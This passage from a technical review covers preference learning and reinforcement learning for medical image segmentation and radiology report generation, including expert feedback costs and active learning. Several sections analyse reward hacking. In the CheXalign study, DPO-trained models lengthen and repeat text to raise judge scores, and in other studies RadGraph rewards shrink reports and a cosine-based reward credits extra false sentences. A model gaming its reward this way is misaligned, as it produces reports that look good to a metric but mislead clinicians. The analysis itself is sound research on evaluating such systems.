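Experts have had more limited roles in training other image generators. In *Human-Guided Shade Artifact Suppression in CBCT-to-MDCT Translation via Schrödinger Bridge* (2025), experts marked 4,075 slices as good and 712 as bad to train a model that converts cone-beam CT, a type of scan prone to dark shading, into images like those of a standard hospital scanner. They also chose the best version of a slice through a knockout tournament, comparing two images at a time. With eight candidates, a tournament takes seven comparisons, whereas comparing every pair takes 28, but the tournament only identifies the best image and doesn't show how the others rank.

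In *Doctor Approved* (2025), a dermatologist wrote a checklist for each skin disease rather than judging images for training. Each checklist covered the location, type, shape, size, colour and texture of the disease's lesions. A language model that accepts images then scored synthetic pictures against the checklist. The developers used the scores both as rewards and to choose pairs for DPO. One expert's checklists can be used to score any number of images, provided that the language model can recognise the features they describe.

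*Towards Application Aligned Synthetic Surgical Image Synthesis* (2025) replaces the expert with a model trained for a later task, such as classifying surgical images. This model scores the synthetic images, and the scores determine which ones count as preferred.

### Better or worse outlines

Comparisons seem well suited to outlining, because a doctor can often see that one outline is better than another without redrawing either. *Beyond Manual Annotation* uses such comparisons to train an agent that receives an image and its current outline and chooses where to click. The program then gives the same label to all patches of the image that look similar to the clicked one, which produces a new outline. The agent gets a reward of +1 if the new outline is better than the old one and −1 if it is not.

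The program keeps the new outline only if it is better. After five clicks per image, it trains an outlining network on the results and adapts the network that measures similarity between patches. The outlining network then supplies the starting outlines for the next round.

The paper reports tests on images of bowel polyps and skin lesions, and on breast ultrasound scans. On all three, the outlining network's Dice score rose over the five rounds. From the second round on, the outlines from the agent's clicks also became more consistent, and many scored above 80%. Scores were lowest on ultrasound, perhaps because the similarity network was first trained mainly on ordinary photographs. The program keeps a new outline only if it is better, so even random clicks would bring some improvement. The rising scores alone therefore do not show how well the agent learned where to click.

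In these experiments, a program made the comparisons, rating a new outline as better if its Dice score against the stored answer had risen. Even a rise from 80.0% to 80.1% would count, though few people could see it. The paper acknowledges that real experts are less consistent and care more about clinical relevance than about overlap. The reward is also the same +1 whether a click finds a missed polyp or trims the edge of one.

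The number of judgements would also be a problem for a real expert. The polyp collection has 1,450 images, and five rounds of five clicks on each would make 36,250 comparisons, or about 30 hours of work at three seconds per comparison. The paper also describes no separate test set, so its scores measure how well the method outlines the images it received feedback on, not new ones.

### Ranking several outlines at once

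Konwer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing SAM with Efficient Prompting and Preference Optimization*, applied a form of DPO to outlines. They first trained an outlining model on a tenth of the stored outlines in a dataset. For further images, the model then produced four candidate outlines, and a "virtual annotator" ranked them by how much they overlapped with the stored answer. If $\rho_i$ is the value of $\rho$ for candidate $i$, measured against the model from the first stage, the loss is

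$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\rho_1 + 0.5\,\rho_2 - 0.5\,\rho_3 - \rho_4\big)$$

with the candidates in order from best to worst. Training therefore raises the probability of the best two relative to the worst two, with most weight on the extremes. The table compares rankings with additional outlines, in Dice scores.

| Training data | Chest X-ray | Breast ultrasound | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|---|
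| Outlines for 10% of images | 75.60 | 73.62 | 74.77 |
| The same, plus rankings for another 10% | 78.87 | 75.88 | 77.69 |
| Outlines for 20% of images | 79.13 | 81.38 | 79.20 |

For the same number of images, rankings improved the model almost as much as outlines did on chest X-rays, but less than a third as much on breast tumours. The difference may come from how the model produces the four candidate outlines. It cuts off a single probability map at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so each outline lies inside the one before. A ranking can therefore show that the outline should be larger or smaller, which is useful for lungs because their position varies little. But if the model has put a tumour in the wrong place, all four candidates are wrong in the same way, and ranking them cannot correct the error.

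On chest X-rays, training on the full ranking scored slightly higher (78.87) than training on ratings from 1 to 4 (78.41), and both did better than training on the best candidate alone (77.09). Konwer and colleagues describe the ranked images as unannotated, but the virtual annotator needed a stored outline for each one. A person replacing the virtual annotator would have had to rank the candidates for about 2,700 chest X-rays, and to rank again if the program drew new candidates as the model changed.

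Nam, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Agnostic Preference Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation*, also found that different cutoffs produce outlines with too little variety. They instead randomly switch off parts of the network to get more varied outlines, then pair the outline with the highest Dice score with one that scores at least 30 points lower. Because DPO alone often makes training unstable, they add a loss that compares the model's outline directly with the stored one. Training therefore already uses the full answer, so the comparisons add no new information and any benefit must come from how they shape training.

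### Real physicians and the stored outline

Other recent methods also compute their preferences. For microscope images of tissue, *SAMPO-Path* (2025) derives them from stored outlines. *SARFA* (2026) still uses the stored outline as the standard, but it prefers the outline whose radiomic features, which are measurements of properties such as shape and texture, are closest to those of the stored one.

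*Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges* (2026) comes somewhat closer to clinical conditions. Its judge is a network trained on a separate set of labelled images, so it can rank outlines for images with no stored answer, and it sometimes ranks them wrongly. But its mistakes may not resemble a doctor's. None of these outlining methods trained on clinicians' comparisons.

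Physicians compared outlines in *XFlow* (2026), but only to evaluate a finished model, which outlines abnormalities on chest X-rays in response to written instructions. For each of 95 cases, three physicians ranked the stored outline, XFlow's outline and one from an earlier system called ROSALIA, without knowing which was which. In versions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow for ties, fitted to these rankings, the stored outline scored only 0.141 higher than XFlow's, so a physician who preferred one of the two would choose the stored outline about 53% of the time.

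A program that compares Dice scores would always choose the stored outline, because no other outline can match it better than it matches itself. If such a program supplied the preferences, training would keep pushing the model towards the stored outline even where physicians were almost evenly divided.

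## Preference learning for systems that write radiology reports

After reading a chest X-ray, a radiologist writes a report whose findings section describes what the image shows. A vision-language model, which generates text from images, can draft this section for the radiologist to check. In a study at Northwestern University, AI drafts made documentation 15.5% more efficient in live practice without reducing accuracy, according to Morton in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*.

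Hospitals keep large archives of scans and reports, so developers usually start with supervised learning. The model learns to predict each word of the archived report, so it learns the style of a report more reliably than the facts. If the archived report reads "There is no left pleural effusion" (no fluid around the left lung), the draft "There is a left pleural effusion" matches five of the six words but means the opposite. "The left pleural space is clear" matches only three but is correct. The wrong draft would score higher on measures of word overlap, such as BLEU and ROUGE. Some developers still use such scores as rewards, for example in *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* (2025).

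The archived report is also an imperfect standard. Harrison.ai's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) cites an evaluation in which radiologists' own reports were clinically acceptable in only 79.6% of ratings, compared with 65.4% for drafts from the previous version of the company's model.

### Comparisons, edits and judges

Radiologists can supply preferences by comparing reports. In a typical procedure, described in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), a radiologist sees an X-ray with two reports, one from the AI system and one from the archive, without knowing which is which, and chooses the more useful one or calls them equivalent. The study used these choices to evaluate a finished model. Training a model on preferences requires many more, and Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding large language models for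 radiology*, explain that the amount of feedback required from radiologists has held this approach back. In their own example of reinforcement learning from human feedback in radiology, an automated judge supplies the preferences.

Edits could take less extra work to collect, because a radiologist who uses drafts has to correct them anyway. Each edit yields a preference pair, with the edited report preferred to the draft. But not every edit corrects a mistake. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) studies this problem in clinicians' edits to AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays, which are not imaging reports. It separates "global" edits from "personal" ones. Global edits are those most clinicians would make given the same draft and patient records, such as replacing a vague admission diagnosis with the one established during the stay. Personal edits reflect style or a different threshold for including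 information, and shortening a sentence may be one of these. A shared model trained on both kinds would learn a mixture of its users' habits.

In imaging, too, the model and the person editing its draft need to have the same records. If a radiologist adds a fact from an earlier CT scan that the model never received, training on that edit teaches the model to state facts that are not in its input. *Actionable Feedback* also records the intent behind each edit, such as adding a consultation that the draft omitted, which makes it easier to identify edits worth learning from.

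Radiologists have also corrected AI-written X-ray reports line by line, deleting, rewriting or inserting lines. *FineRadScore* (2024) used these corrections to test whether a language model meant to evaluate reports would make the same changes, not to train a report writer.

Most developers use a program that scores each draft against the archived report. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) treats radiologists' rankings as too expensive to collect and uses several such scores instead. The word "preference" can therefore be misleading. *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization* (2024) criticises a competing model for being unable to adapt to radiologists' preferences, but represents those preferences as weights on automated scores. The competing model was better at reporting the right findings, with an F1 score of 0.389 against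 0.353 for the paper's own model.

### Eighty thousand preferences without a radiologist

Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this substitution in detail in *CheXalign*. They started with CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised training, and 80,000 examples from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. CheXagent wrote four drafts for each example. A language model called GREEN scored each draft against the archived report, and the highest- and lowest-scoring drafts became a preference pair. The researchers discarded the 1.6% of examples where all four scores were equal.

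GREEN looks for six kinds of error: a false finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the archived report does not make, and an omitted comparison. Its score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}}$$

A draft with three matched findings and two significant errors scores 0.6. The preferred drafts averaged 0.63 and the rejected ones 0.26.

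The researchers trained CheXagent on these pairs with DPO and four related methods. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the two drafts, whereas DPO keeps widening it. KTO needs only individual drafts marked good or bad, not pairs. ORPO adds a penalty for the rejected draft to ordinary supervised training, and SimPO averages a draft's score over its words so that length brings no advantage. Four radiologists then compared each tuned model's report with the original model's on 60 test cases.

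| Method | GREEN score | Words per report | False findings per report | Missed findings per report | Radiologists preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.249 | 63 | 1.82 | 2.40 | – |
| DPO | 0.354 | 158 | 1.16 | 2.43 | 17% |
| IPO | 0.349 | 113 | 1.23 | 2.37 | 23% |
| KTO | 0.340 | 78 | 1.47 | 2.07 | 55% |
| ORPO | 0.322 | 69 | 1.46 | 2.14 | 62% |
| SimPO | 0.315 | 64 | 1.28 | 2.39 | 48% |

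The two methods with the highest GREEN scores did worst in the radiologists' evaluation. DPO also produced the largest of the study's main gains, raising the GREEN score by 57.4% on a second collection, CheXpert Plus. Its reports there were more than three times as long as the original model's, and much of the additional text repeated earlier words or sentences.

ORPO's 62% is encouraging, and the radiologists' most common reason for choosing its reports was that they contained less false information. But the standard error is 6 percentage points, so the result is only just distinguishable from an even split. The results for KTO and SimPO are not distinguishable from an even split. The only clear effects in the reader study are the two negative ones.

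### How repetition can raise the score

The preferred drafts averaged 56 words and the rejected ones 53. DPO amplified this difference until the model's reports were nearly three times as long as the average preferred draft, despite the penalty for departing from the original model.

The error counts suggest why these reports got higher GREEN scores. If every report had the average number of errors, the original model's score would correspond to about 1.6 matched findings and 4.9 errors per report, and the DPO model's to about 2.3 matches and 4.2 errors. These figures are rough, because an average of ratios is not the ratio of the averages. Fewer errors alone would have raised the score only to about 0.28, so most of the gain must have come from extra matches. But the DPO model missed as many findings as the original model, so few of the extra matches can be abnormalities that the original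 model had overlooked. GREEN may have counted repeated findings more than once, or credited routine normal statements that it would not have counted as significant errors if they were missing.

In a later version of the study, Hein and colleagues used about 148,000 training examples and tried length-controlled DPO. In the notation used earlier for DPO, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

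where $|y|$ is the length of a draft in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.01. At the start of training, a pair whose preferred draft is 50 tokens longer has a loss of 0.47 instead of 0.69, and its influence on the weights falls by about a quarter. If the preferred draft is 50 tokens shorter, its influence rises by about a quarter. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the better draft did not win by being longer.

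Length control improved the scores given by the judge, GREEN. On CheXpert Plus, plain DPO raised the GREEN score by 30% but a length-adjusted version of it by only 10%, while length-controlled DPO raised both by about 32%. The researchers also used CheXbert, a program that detects 14 categories, such as pneumonia and fractures, in the text of a report. Length control removed nearly all of the gain on this more independent measure. On MIMIC-CXR, plain DPO raised the average CheXbert score from 47.9 to 51.4, but length-controlled DPO raised it only to 48.1.

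### A different judge, and a loss the average hides

In the later version, the researchers also tried BERTScore as the judge. It improved CheXagent more than GREEN did, with CheXbert averages of 53.7 for DPO and 54.6 for KTO. BERTScore compares the meanings of words using a general language model, and the researchers had originally rejected it because similar-looking sentences can have opposite clinical meanings.

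For a stronger model, CheXagent-2, the order was reversed. GREEN raised the CheXbert average from 55.1 to 56.4, while BERTScore left it almost unchanged at 55.0. BERTScore also raised the CheXbert score pooled over all 14 categories from 57.8 to 59.7, but the F1 score for pneumonia fell from 0.284 to 0.066, while the scores for an enlarged heart and for medical devices rose. A clinician would probably reject this exchange, because pneumonia is one of the main reasons for taking a chest X-ray. With GREEN, the pneumonia score rose to 0.325, but the score for fractures fell from 0.330 to 0.255.

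For this version, a radiologist marked errors in 18 reports on three cases. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that larger reader studies are still needed.

### Group-relative policy optimisation for reports

During 2025 and 2026, many developers moved from DPO to GRPO, the method that trained MedSAM-Agent, in which the model writes new drafts throughout training. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used eight drafts per image. With $A_i$ as the advantage of draft $i$ within its group, calculated as before, training maximises

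$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{KL}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the draft's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. In practice, the calculation runs word by word. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of 1.5, making a word 10% more likely raises its term from 1.5 to 1.65. The term stops growing at 1.8, when the word is 20% more likely. The last term is the usual KL penalty, which is weak in this study because $\beta$ is 0.01.

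The study processed about 154,000 images and prompts, for a total of about 1.2 million drafts. A radiologist who spent one minute on each draft would need about ten years of full-time work. GRPO at this scale therefore depends on a reward that a program can compute.

The reward in this case was the negative of RadCliQ, a measure that combines several automated scores and for which lower values are better. Its developers had fitted the weights to radiologists' error counts, so a small amount of expert judgement shaped a very large number of rewards. Most rewards were below zero, so the researchers gave −3 to any output without a final report. If such outputs had received zero, the model could have received a higher reward for omitting the report than for attempting one.

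They also tried a reward based on RadGraph, which extracts entities, such as "effusion" and "left", and the relations between them. The reward was an F1 score for how well the entities and relations in a draft matched those in the archived report. Suppose the archived report contains four facts and a draft contains three, two of them correct. Precision is then 2/3, recall is 1/2 and the F1 score is 0.57. Training on this reward improved only the RadGraph score and produced very short reports. Optimising a score can shorten reports as well as lengthen them, and a length penalty alone would not have prevented this.

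### Choosing what the judge counts

Error-counting judges such as GREEN agree better with human evaluators than simpler scores do, but they are slow. *EditGRPO* (2025) therefore used the sum of several faster clinical scores as its reward. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) did include a language-model judge, CheXprompt, and combined it with word overlap, similarity of meaning and RadGraph matching to reward its model, UniRG-CXR. The model was trained on data from more than 560,000 studies at over 80 institutions, and it beat the previous best by more than 50% on two test collections. A mixed reward makes it harder for a model to gain on one score by sacrificing the others, but it leaves fewer independent scores for testing the result.

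GRPO has brought gains beyond chest X-rays. *Astra* (2026), a model for three-dimensional CT scans, improved on clinical measures across seven collections, with larger gains on data unlike its training set. The results depended strongly on the design of the reward, and also on the collection. Where a collection had few kinds of diagnosis, drafts may often have earned equal rewards, which may have left GRPO too little to learn from.

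A single score for a whole report gives the model little information about which statements were right. If a draft correctly describes an effusion but invents a fracture, its advantage raises or lowers the probability of both statements. This misassigned credit partly averages out over many drafts, but it slows learning. *RadHiera* (2025) therefore gives separate rewards at several levels of the report, to keep the diagnostic summary consistent with the findings. *SDR* (2026) treats the findings as an unordered set and rewards drafts whose set is close to that of the archived report, so mentioning the heart before the lungs does not lower the reward.

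These changes still act only on the text. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) points out that rewarding correct statements does not ensure that the model represents the abnormality properly in the image, so it adds training on image regions. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the model can reach a correct statement through faulty reasoning when the reward checks only the final report.

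Each of these rewards embodies a clinical rule, even if no clinician wrote it. GREEN's formula, for instance, gives every significant error the same weight, so missing a collapsed lung lowers the score no more than misjudging the severity of an effusion. *CRIMSON* (2026) notes that radiologists do not weigh errors equally. In a test of the paper's own judge, three cardiothoracic radiologists rated two candidate reports for each of 100 cases on a scale from 1 to 5. CRIMSON agreed with their preferences more than the other judges did, and almost as much as the radiologists agreed with one another. However, the candidates included randomly chosen reports, which are easy to reject. Eight drafts by one model for the same image are much more alike, so a judge may rank them less reliably.

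### From written guidelines to rewards

Tziakouri and Menolascina's *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) takes the reward directly from experts' written rules. The model decides whether a scan is appropriate for a patient's condition, using the American College of Radiology's Appropriateness Criteria, and does not read images. Expert panels review the evidence for these guidelines and rate each procedure as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate, with a written justification.

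The researchers took about 1,800 combinations of condition and procedure from guidelines on 30 conditions. A language model, under human oversight, reduced the justifications to short factual statements. The best version of the agent trained with GRPO on the reward

$$R = \mathbb{I}[\text{answer correct}]\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(e_i, g_j)$$

plus a small reward for using the right format. Here $e_i$ represents the meaning of one of the experts' $N$ statements, $g_j$ represents one of the agent's sentences, and the cosine measures how similar they are. If the best matches for three expert statements are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a correct answer earns 0.6. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its reasoning.

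This agent's macro F1 score, which weights the three ratings equally, was 18% higher than that of a baseline trained only on correct answers and format. Unlike the baseline, the agent also received summaries of the articles cited in the guidelines, so the reward may account for only part of this improvement.

The formula can also be exploited because it scores only the agent's best match to each expert statement. As long as the answer stays correct, an extra sentence can raise the reward but never lower it, even if the sentence is false. A rule of this kind needs testing for verbosity as much as GREEN does.

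As with the dermatologists' reward table, the experts do their work before training. Their panels decide which answer is right and which reasons count, and the few pages recording those decisions can then be used to score any number of attempts.

### Comparisons with scans the model has not seen

Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one and write that an effusion is "stable" or "improved". A model trained on such reports without the earlier images learns to write comparisons it has no basis for.

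In the first version of the CheXalign study, preference training slightly increased the number of comparisons that were absent from the archived report. As measured by GREEN, this number rose from 0.071 per report before tuning to 0.123 after DPO. DPO also made the reports longer, which can explain the increase, because the number per word fell. After SimPO, the number per report rose to 0.087 although the reports stayed the same length. Missed and false findings were far more common, so they probably decided which draft won in most pairs, and training did little to discourage such comparisons.

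*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) describes training a model specifically to avoid fabricated references to earlier scans. To create the preference pairs, GPT-4 edited about 20,000 MIMIC-CXR reports containing the letters "compar", with the aim of removing every reference to earlier scans. After unusable results were discarded, 19,806 pairs remained, each with the edited report preferred to the original. Because the two reports in a pair differ mainly in these references, the pairs teach the model little besides leaving them out. Vahdati and colleagues describe the result as avoiding fabricated comparisons while maintaining clinical accuracy.

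Other developers remove comparisons with earlier studies from the archived reports, as *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* does for its tests. This also removes useful information, because whether a shadow has grown since last year can matter more than its present size. UniRG-CXR therefore takes the earlier study as an additional input when one is available.

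### Cleaner pairs, and what radiologists make of the result

Preference pairs that differ in only one respect can also reduce other side effects. In *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026), GPT-4o corrects the facts in the model's own draft but keeps the wording, so that the model does not learn a new writing style along with the correction.

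Such edits can still contain mistakes. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) includes a review of 70 edited pairs. The change to the target disease was correct in 68 of 69 judged cases, but only 62 of the 70 preferred reports were clinically correct as a whole. Among the 20 pairs where the disease was labelled as present, 14 preferred reports were correct as a whole. Nearly all the pairs were still usable, because an error that appears in both reports has little effect on the comparison between them, though the model also doesn't learn to remove that error.

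Automated scores can also miss an improvement that a radiologist notices. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) trained existing models without human preferences. A radiologist with 15 years of experience compared one tuned model with its original on 100 cases, preferring the tuned model in 33 and the original in 7, with no preference in 60. On a different collection of X-rays, the two versions differed by less than 0.01 on a RadGraph-based score. The comparison involved only one reader, but its result is much clearer than ORPO's 62%.

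## What expert time costs, and when to ask for it

Researchers often replace clinicians with automated judges because expert time is expensive, but they rarely measure that time, and most studies count corrections or judgements instead. The table converts the counts from three studies into rough hours. Only the 3,936 marks come directly from a paper. The other figures are estimates based on training schedules and numbers of images, assuming one minute for each correction of the robot and four seconds for each judgement. Four seconds is about how long people took to inspect an outline and leave it unchanged in a study of ordinary photographs, which *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews.

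| Study | Feedback | Amount | Who gave it | Estimated expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues, coaching every 20,000 steps | Corrections of the probe | About 7 | Human experts | 7 minutes of correcting, spread over 6 hours |
| The same, every 10,000 steps | Corrections of the probe | About 12 | Human experts | 12 minutes, spread over 4.8 hours |
| The same, every 5,000 steps | Corrections of the probe | About 20 | Human experts | 20 minutes, spread over 4 hours |
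| Sun and colleagues, bone-marrow cells | "Plausible" or "implausible" | 3,936 | One pathologist | 4.4 hours |
| *Beyond Manual Annotation*, polyps | "Better" or "worse" | 36,250 (25 for each of 1,450 images) | A program | 40 hours, if a person had done it |

Whether seven or 20 corrections take less of the expert's time depends on what she does between them. Seven take less if she can do other work, but 20 take less if she has to stay with the robot, because training finishes two hours sooner with 20. The 12-minute gaps in the most frequent coaching are too short for much other work.

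Four seconds is probably too little for the pathologist, who had to check seven aspects of each cell. *Active learning with point supervision for cost-effective panicle detection in cereal crops* cites a median of 9.0 seconds for checking a box drawn around an object in a photograph. At that rate, all the marks would take nearly ten hours. But a tenth of them was enough to clearly improve the generator, and would take an hour or less.

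### Judging an outline 25 times or drawing it once

The better-or-worse method is meant to spare experts the work of drawing outlines. If drawing one outline takes $D$ seconds and the method needs $n$ judgements per image, it saves time only if each judgement takes less than $D/n$ seconds.

In *EAUWSeg* (2025), a dermatologist with more than ten years of experience outlined skin lesions in 20 images, taking an average of 55 seconds for a full outline and 10 seconds for a rough polygon. Skin lesions are a reasonable stand-in for polyps, since both are usually single patches in a colour image. At 55 seconds each, fully outlining the 1,450 polyps would take about 22 hours. Making 25 judgements per image therefore saves time only if each judgement takes less than 2.2 seconds. At four seconds each, the judgements would take nearly twice as long as outlining.

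Results are very different for other structures. *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (2026) reports times for lung nodules, *nnInteractive* (2025) for tumours in three-dimensional scans, and *Enhancing efficiency in paediatric brain tumour segmentation* (2025) for children's brain tumours. The last column shows each time divided by 25.

| What the expert draws | Time per outline | Break-even time per judgement |
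|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion, rough polygon | 10 s | 0.4 s |
| Lung nodule, senior radiologist | 14.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Skin lesion, full outline | 55 s | 2.2 s |
| 3D tumour, with an interactive tool | 179 s | 7.2 s |
| Child's brain tumour (T2 region), correcting an AI outline | 8 min 14 s | 20 s |
| 3D tumour, by hand | 635 s | 25 s |
| Child's brain tumour (T2 region), by hand | 48 min 25 s | 116 s |

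Judgements could save a lot of time on large three-dimensional tumours, but each one would also take longer because the expert has to scroll through two versions of the outline. It would also be fairer to compare judgements with using an interactive tool or correcting an AI outline, which many departments could do instead. Later judgements may be slower too. In the photograph study, later rounds of correction took longer, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. Differences between two nearly identical outlines are also hard to find.

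The method could also use fewer judgements. At four seconds each, 13 or fewer per image would take less time than a 55-second outline. Scribbles are also quick. *Size Aware Cross-shape Scribble Supervision for Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) used a polyp collection of the same size, in which annotators drew two straight lines across each polyp and one across the background. Each line needs two endpoints, so at three seconds per click, an image with one polyp would take about 18 seconds.

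Non-specialists can also draw the outlines. For *Kvasir-SEG* (2019), a collection that supplied many of the polyp images, an engineer and a doctor drew them and an experienced gastroenterologist reviewed them, so the specialist looked at each image once instead of 25 times. *Fast machine learning annotation in the medical domain* similarly divides the annotation of colonoscopy videos between experts and non-experts. Gastroenterologists spent 0.5 to 1 minute per video, compared with at least 10 to 80 minutes when they did all the annotation in a standard tool. Only two experts took part, and the total time saved was smaller because most of the work moved to other people.

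Few studies put a price on expert time. Sporring describes one, XpertLoop, in which experts corrected a model's outlines instead of drawing their own. This saved up to 90.3% of the time for kidneys and 48.2% for kidney tumours. The estimated saving for tumours was $5.63 per examination, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of $7.26 to a gain of $26.09. The timing used the finished model, so it excludes the time experts had already spent on corrections to train it.

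### Which case to ask about

Active learning tries to reduce the number of questions by letting the program choose them. The simplest version, uncertainty sampling, asks about the image or region where the prediction is least certain. For a voxel with tumour probability $p$, the usual measure is entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0.47 bits at 90% or 10%. But a model may predict 50% because it lacks training on this kind of tissue, in which case an expert's answer would teach it something. It may also predict 50% because the edge is so blurred that experts would disagree, which makes any one expert's answer close to random.

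A method called BALD separates these causes by comparing several plausible versions of the model. It takes the entropy of their average prediction and subtracts the average of their individual entropies:

$$\text{BALD} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Suppose one version of the model gives a voxel a 90% chance of being tumour and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, and BALD is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. An expert's answer would show which version to trust. If both versions give 50%, the entropy of the average is still 1 bit, but BALD is 0. A program that chooses several questions at once must also avoid duplicates, because neighbouring slices of one tumour often raise the same question.

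Using a model's uncertainty to decide when to ask an expert has had mixed results. In XpertLoop's experiments, a rule that combined entropy (a measure of uncertainty) with the size of the structure needed fewer rounds of training than random selection, but entropy alone sometimes did worse than random. Another study in Sporring's review found that putting uncertain images first did not consistently beat a random order.

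Uncertain regions can also take longer to annotate, so CEREALS, a system for outlining objects in street scenes, predicts both how uncertain each region is and how many clicks it will need. In simulation, it reached 95% of the performance of training on the full data with 17% of the clicks, while selection by entropy alone needed 34%. A program supplied the labels, so the study did not measure how much human time this would save.

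### Whether to ask at all

During clinical use, the program has three choices for each case: accept its own output, ask the clinician a question, or defer, which means handing over the whole case. The expected value of information gives a way to choose. In the form that Zhu uses in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, the net value of a question is

$$V = J_{\text{now}} - \mathbb{E}\big[J_{\text{after}}\big] - c$$

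where $J_{\text{now}}$ is the expected cost of the better of accepting and deferring at present, $J_{\text{after}}$ is the same cost once the answer is in, and $c$ is the cost of asking. The program should ask only if $V$ is positive.

Suppose a program has outlined a tumour and measures the burden of each action in minutes of expert work. Releasing an unacceptable outline counts as 60 minutes, redrawing it from scratch as 8, and asking a question about one edge as 0.5. For simplicity, assume that a redrawn outline is always good.

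In the first case, one edge is doubtful and has a 10% chance of making the outline unacceptable. Accepting the outline has an expected loss of 6 minutes, so it is better than redrawing it. If the clinician checks that edge and one click would repair any mistake there, the expected loss after the question is zero. The question is worth 6 − 0 − 0.5 = 5.5 minutes.

In the second case, the tumour is scattered over many slices, and the chance that the outline is unacceptable is 50%, so uncertainty sampling would have picked this case first. Accepting the outline would lose an expected 30 minutes, so the program should defer to the clinician, which takes 8. A reassuring answer about one edge would lower the chance of failure only to 40%, and accepting would still lose an expected 24 minutes. The clinician will have to redraw the outline whatever she answers, so the question is worth 8 − 8 − 0.5,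 or −0.5 minutes.

A question is also not worth asking when it would save too little time. If the chance of failure in the first case were 0.5%, accepting without asking would lose only 0.3 minutes on average, less than the question takes.

The result depends heavily on the 60-minute penalty for a bad outline, which is a value judgement like the entries in a reward table. If the penalty were only 15 minutes, the expected penalty for accepting the scattered tumour's outline would be 7.5 minutes, and the program should accept it instead of deferring. A slightly misplaced edge may hardly matter for measuring a tumour's volume but be dangerous when planning radiotherapy beside the spinal cord, so each use needs its own figure.

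### Errors that a click can reach

Zhu's paper on few-shot segmentation, in which a model learns to outline a new structure from a handful of examples, proposes two separate budgets for expert help. $K$ is the number of example outlines that experts supply at the start, and $B$ limits the help available for each new case, for instance in minutes, interruptions or corrected area. Combining the two can hide which kind of help takes more time. Five example outlines at 55 seconds each take less than five minutes and are needed only once, while 30 seconds of help per patient adds up to more than eight hours over 1,000 patients. By this standard, a method that needs unlimited corrections is not few-shot, even if it starts with very few examples.

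The next step is to work out which errors the remaining budget could fix. Let $\mathcal{M}(s)$ be all the outlines the program could reach from its current state $s$, given the questions it can still afford and the answers it might receive. The correctable set contains those that clinicians would accept:

$$\mathcal{M}^{C}(s) = \{\hat{y} \in \mathcal{M}(s) : \hat{y} \text{ meets the clinical standard}\}$$

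If this set is empty, no question within the budget can lead to an acceptable outline, so the program should defer. Whether an error is correctable depends on the tool and the budget as well as on the image. For example, one background click may remove a serious error such as a leak into a neighbouring organ, but a small disagreement over a blurred edge may remain after any number of clicks. Because a click conveys little information, it can help the model choose among outlines it already rates as plausible, but it cannot teach the model about an unfamiliar type of scan.

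In practice, the program cannot compute the correctable set because the correct outline is unknown. Zhu suggests training a network on simulated and recorded interactions to estimate the chance that the set contains anything. The program would ask a question only if this chance were high enough and the question had a positive net value. When a system is new and nobody knows how clinicians will respond, the program would calculate that value from the least helpful plausible responses, and so ask even less often.

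This proposal has a pilot design but no data yet. The pilot needs no clinicians, because several simulated users would try to repair each outline within a fixed budget. The researchers would record whether any of them succeeded, then train a network to predict this on some types of scan and test it on others. The proposal would fail if the network did no better on the new scans than chance or an ordinary estimate of outline quality. Another test would remove the check for correctable errors. If performance stayed the same, the check would be useless. Because the users are simulated, even a good result would not show that the method saves clinicians time.

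The main objection is that all these decisions rely on estimates of risk, which are least reliable on rare cases. Neural networks are often overconfident, and their probabilities become less accurate on new scanners or unusual anatomy. Measuring how unusual a scan looks does not solve this, because its appearance can be a poor guide to how hard it is to outline. The program could then interrupt clinicians over unusual scans that it had outlined correctly, while accepting wrong outlines that it had rated as likely to be correct.

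Zhu acknowledges the problem and says it also affects the estimate of correctability. If the simulated users are better at repairing outlines than real clinicians, the program will overestimate how much asking would help. Overconfidence is more dangerous because the program doesn't ask by default, so nobody looks at an outline that it wrongly rates as safe.

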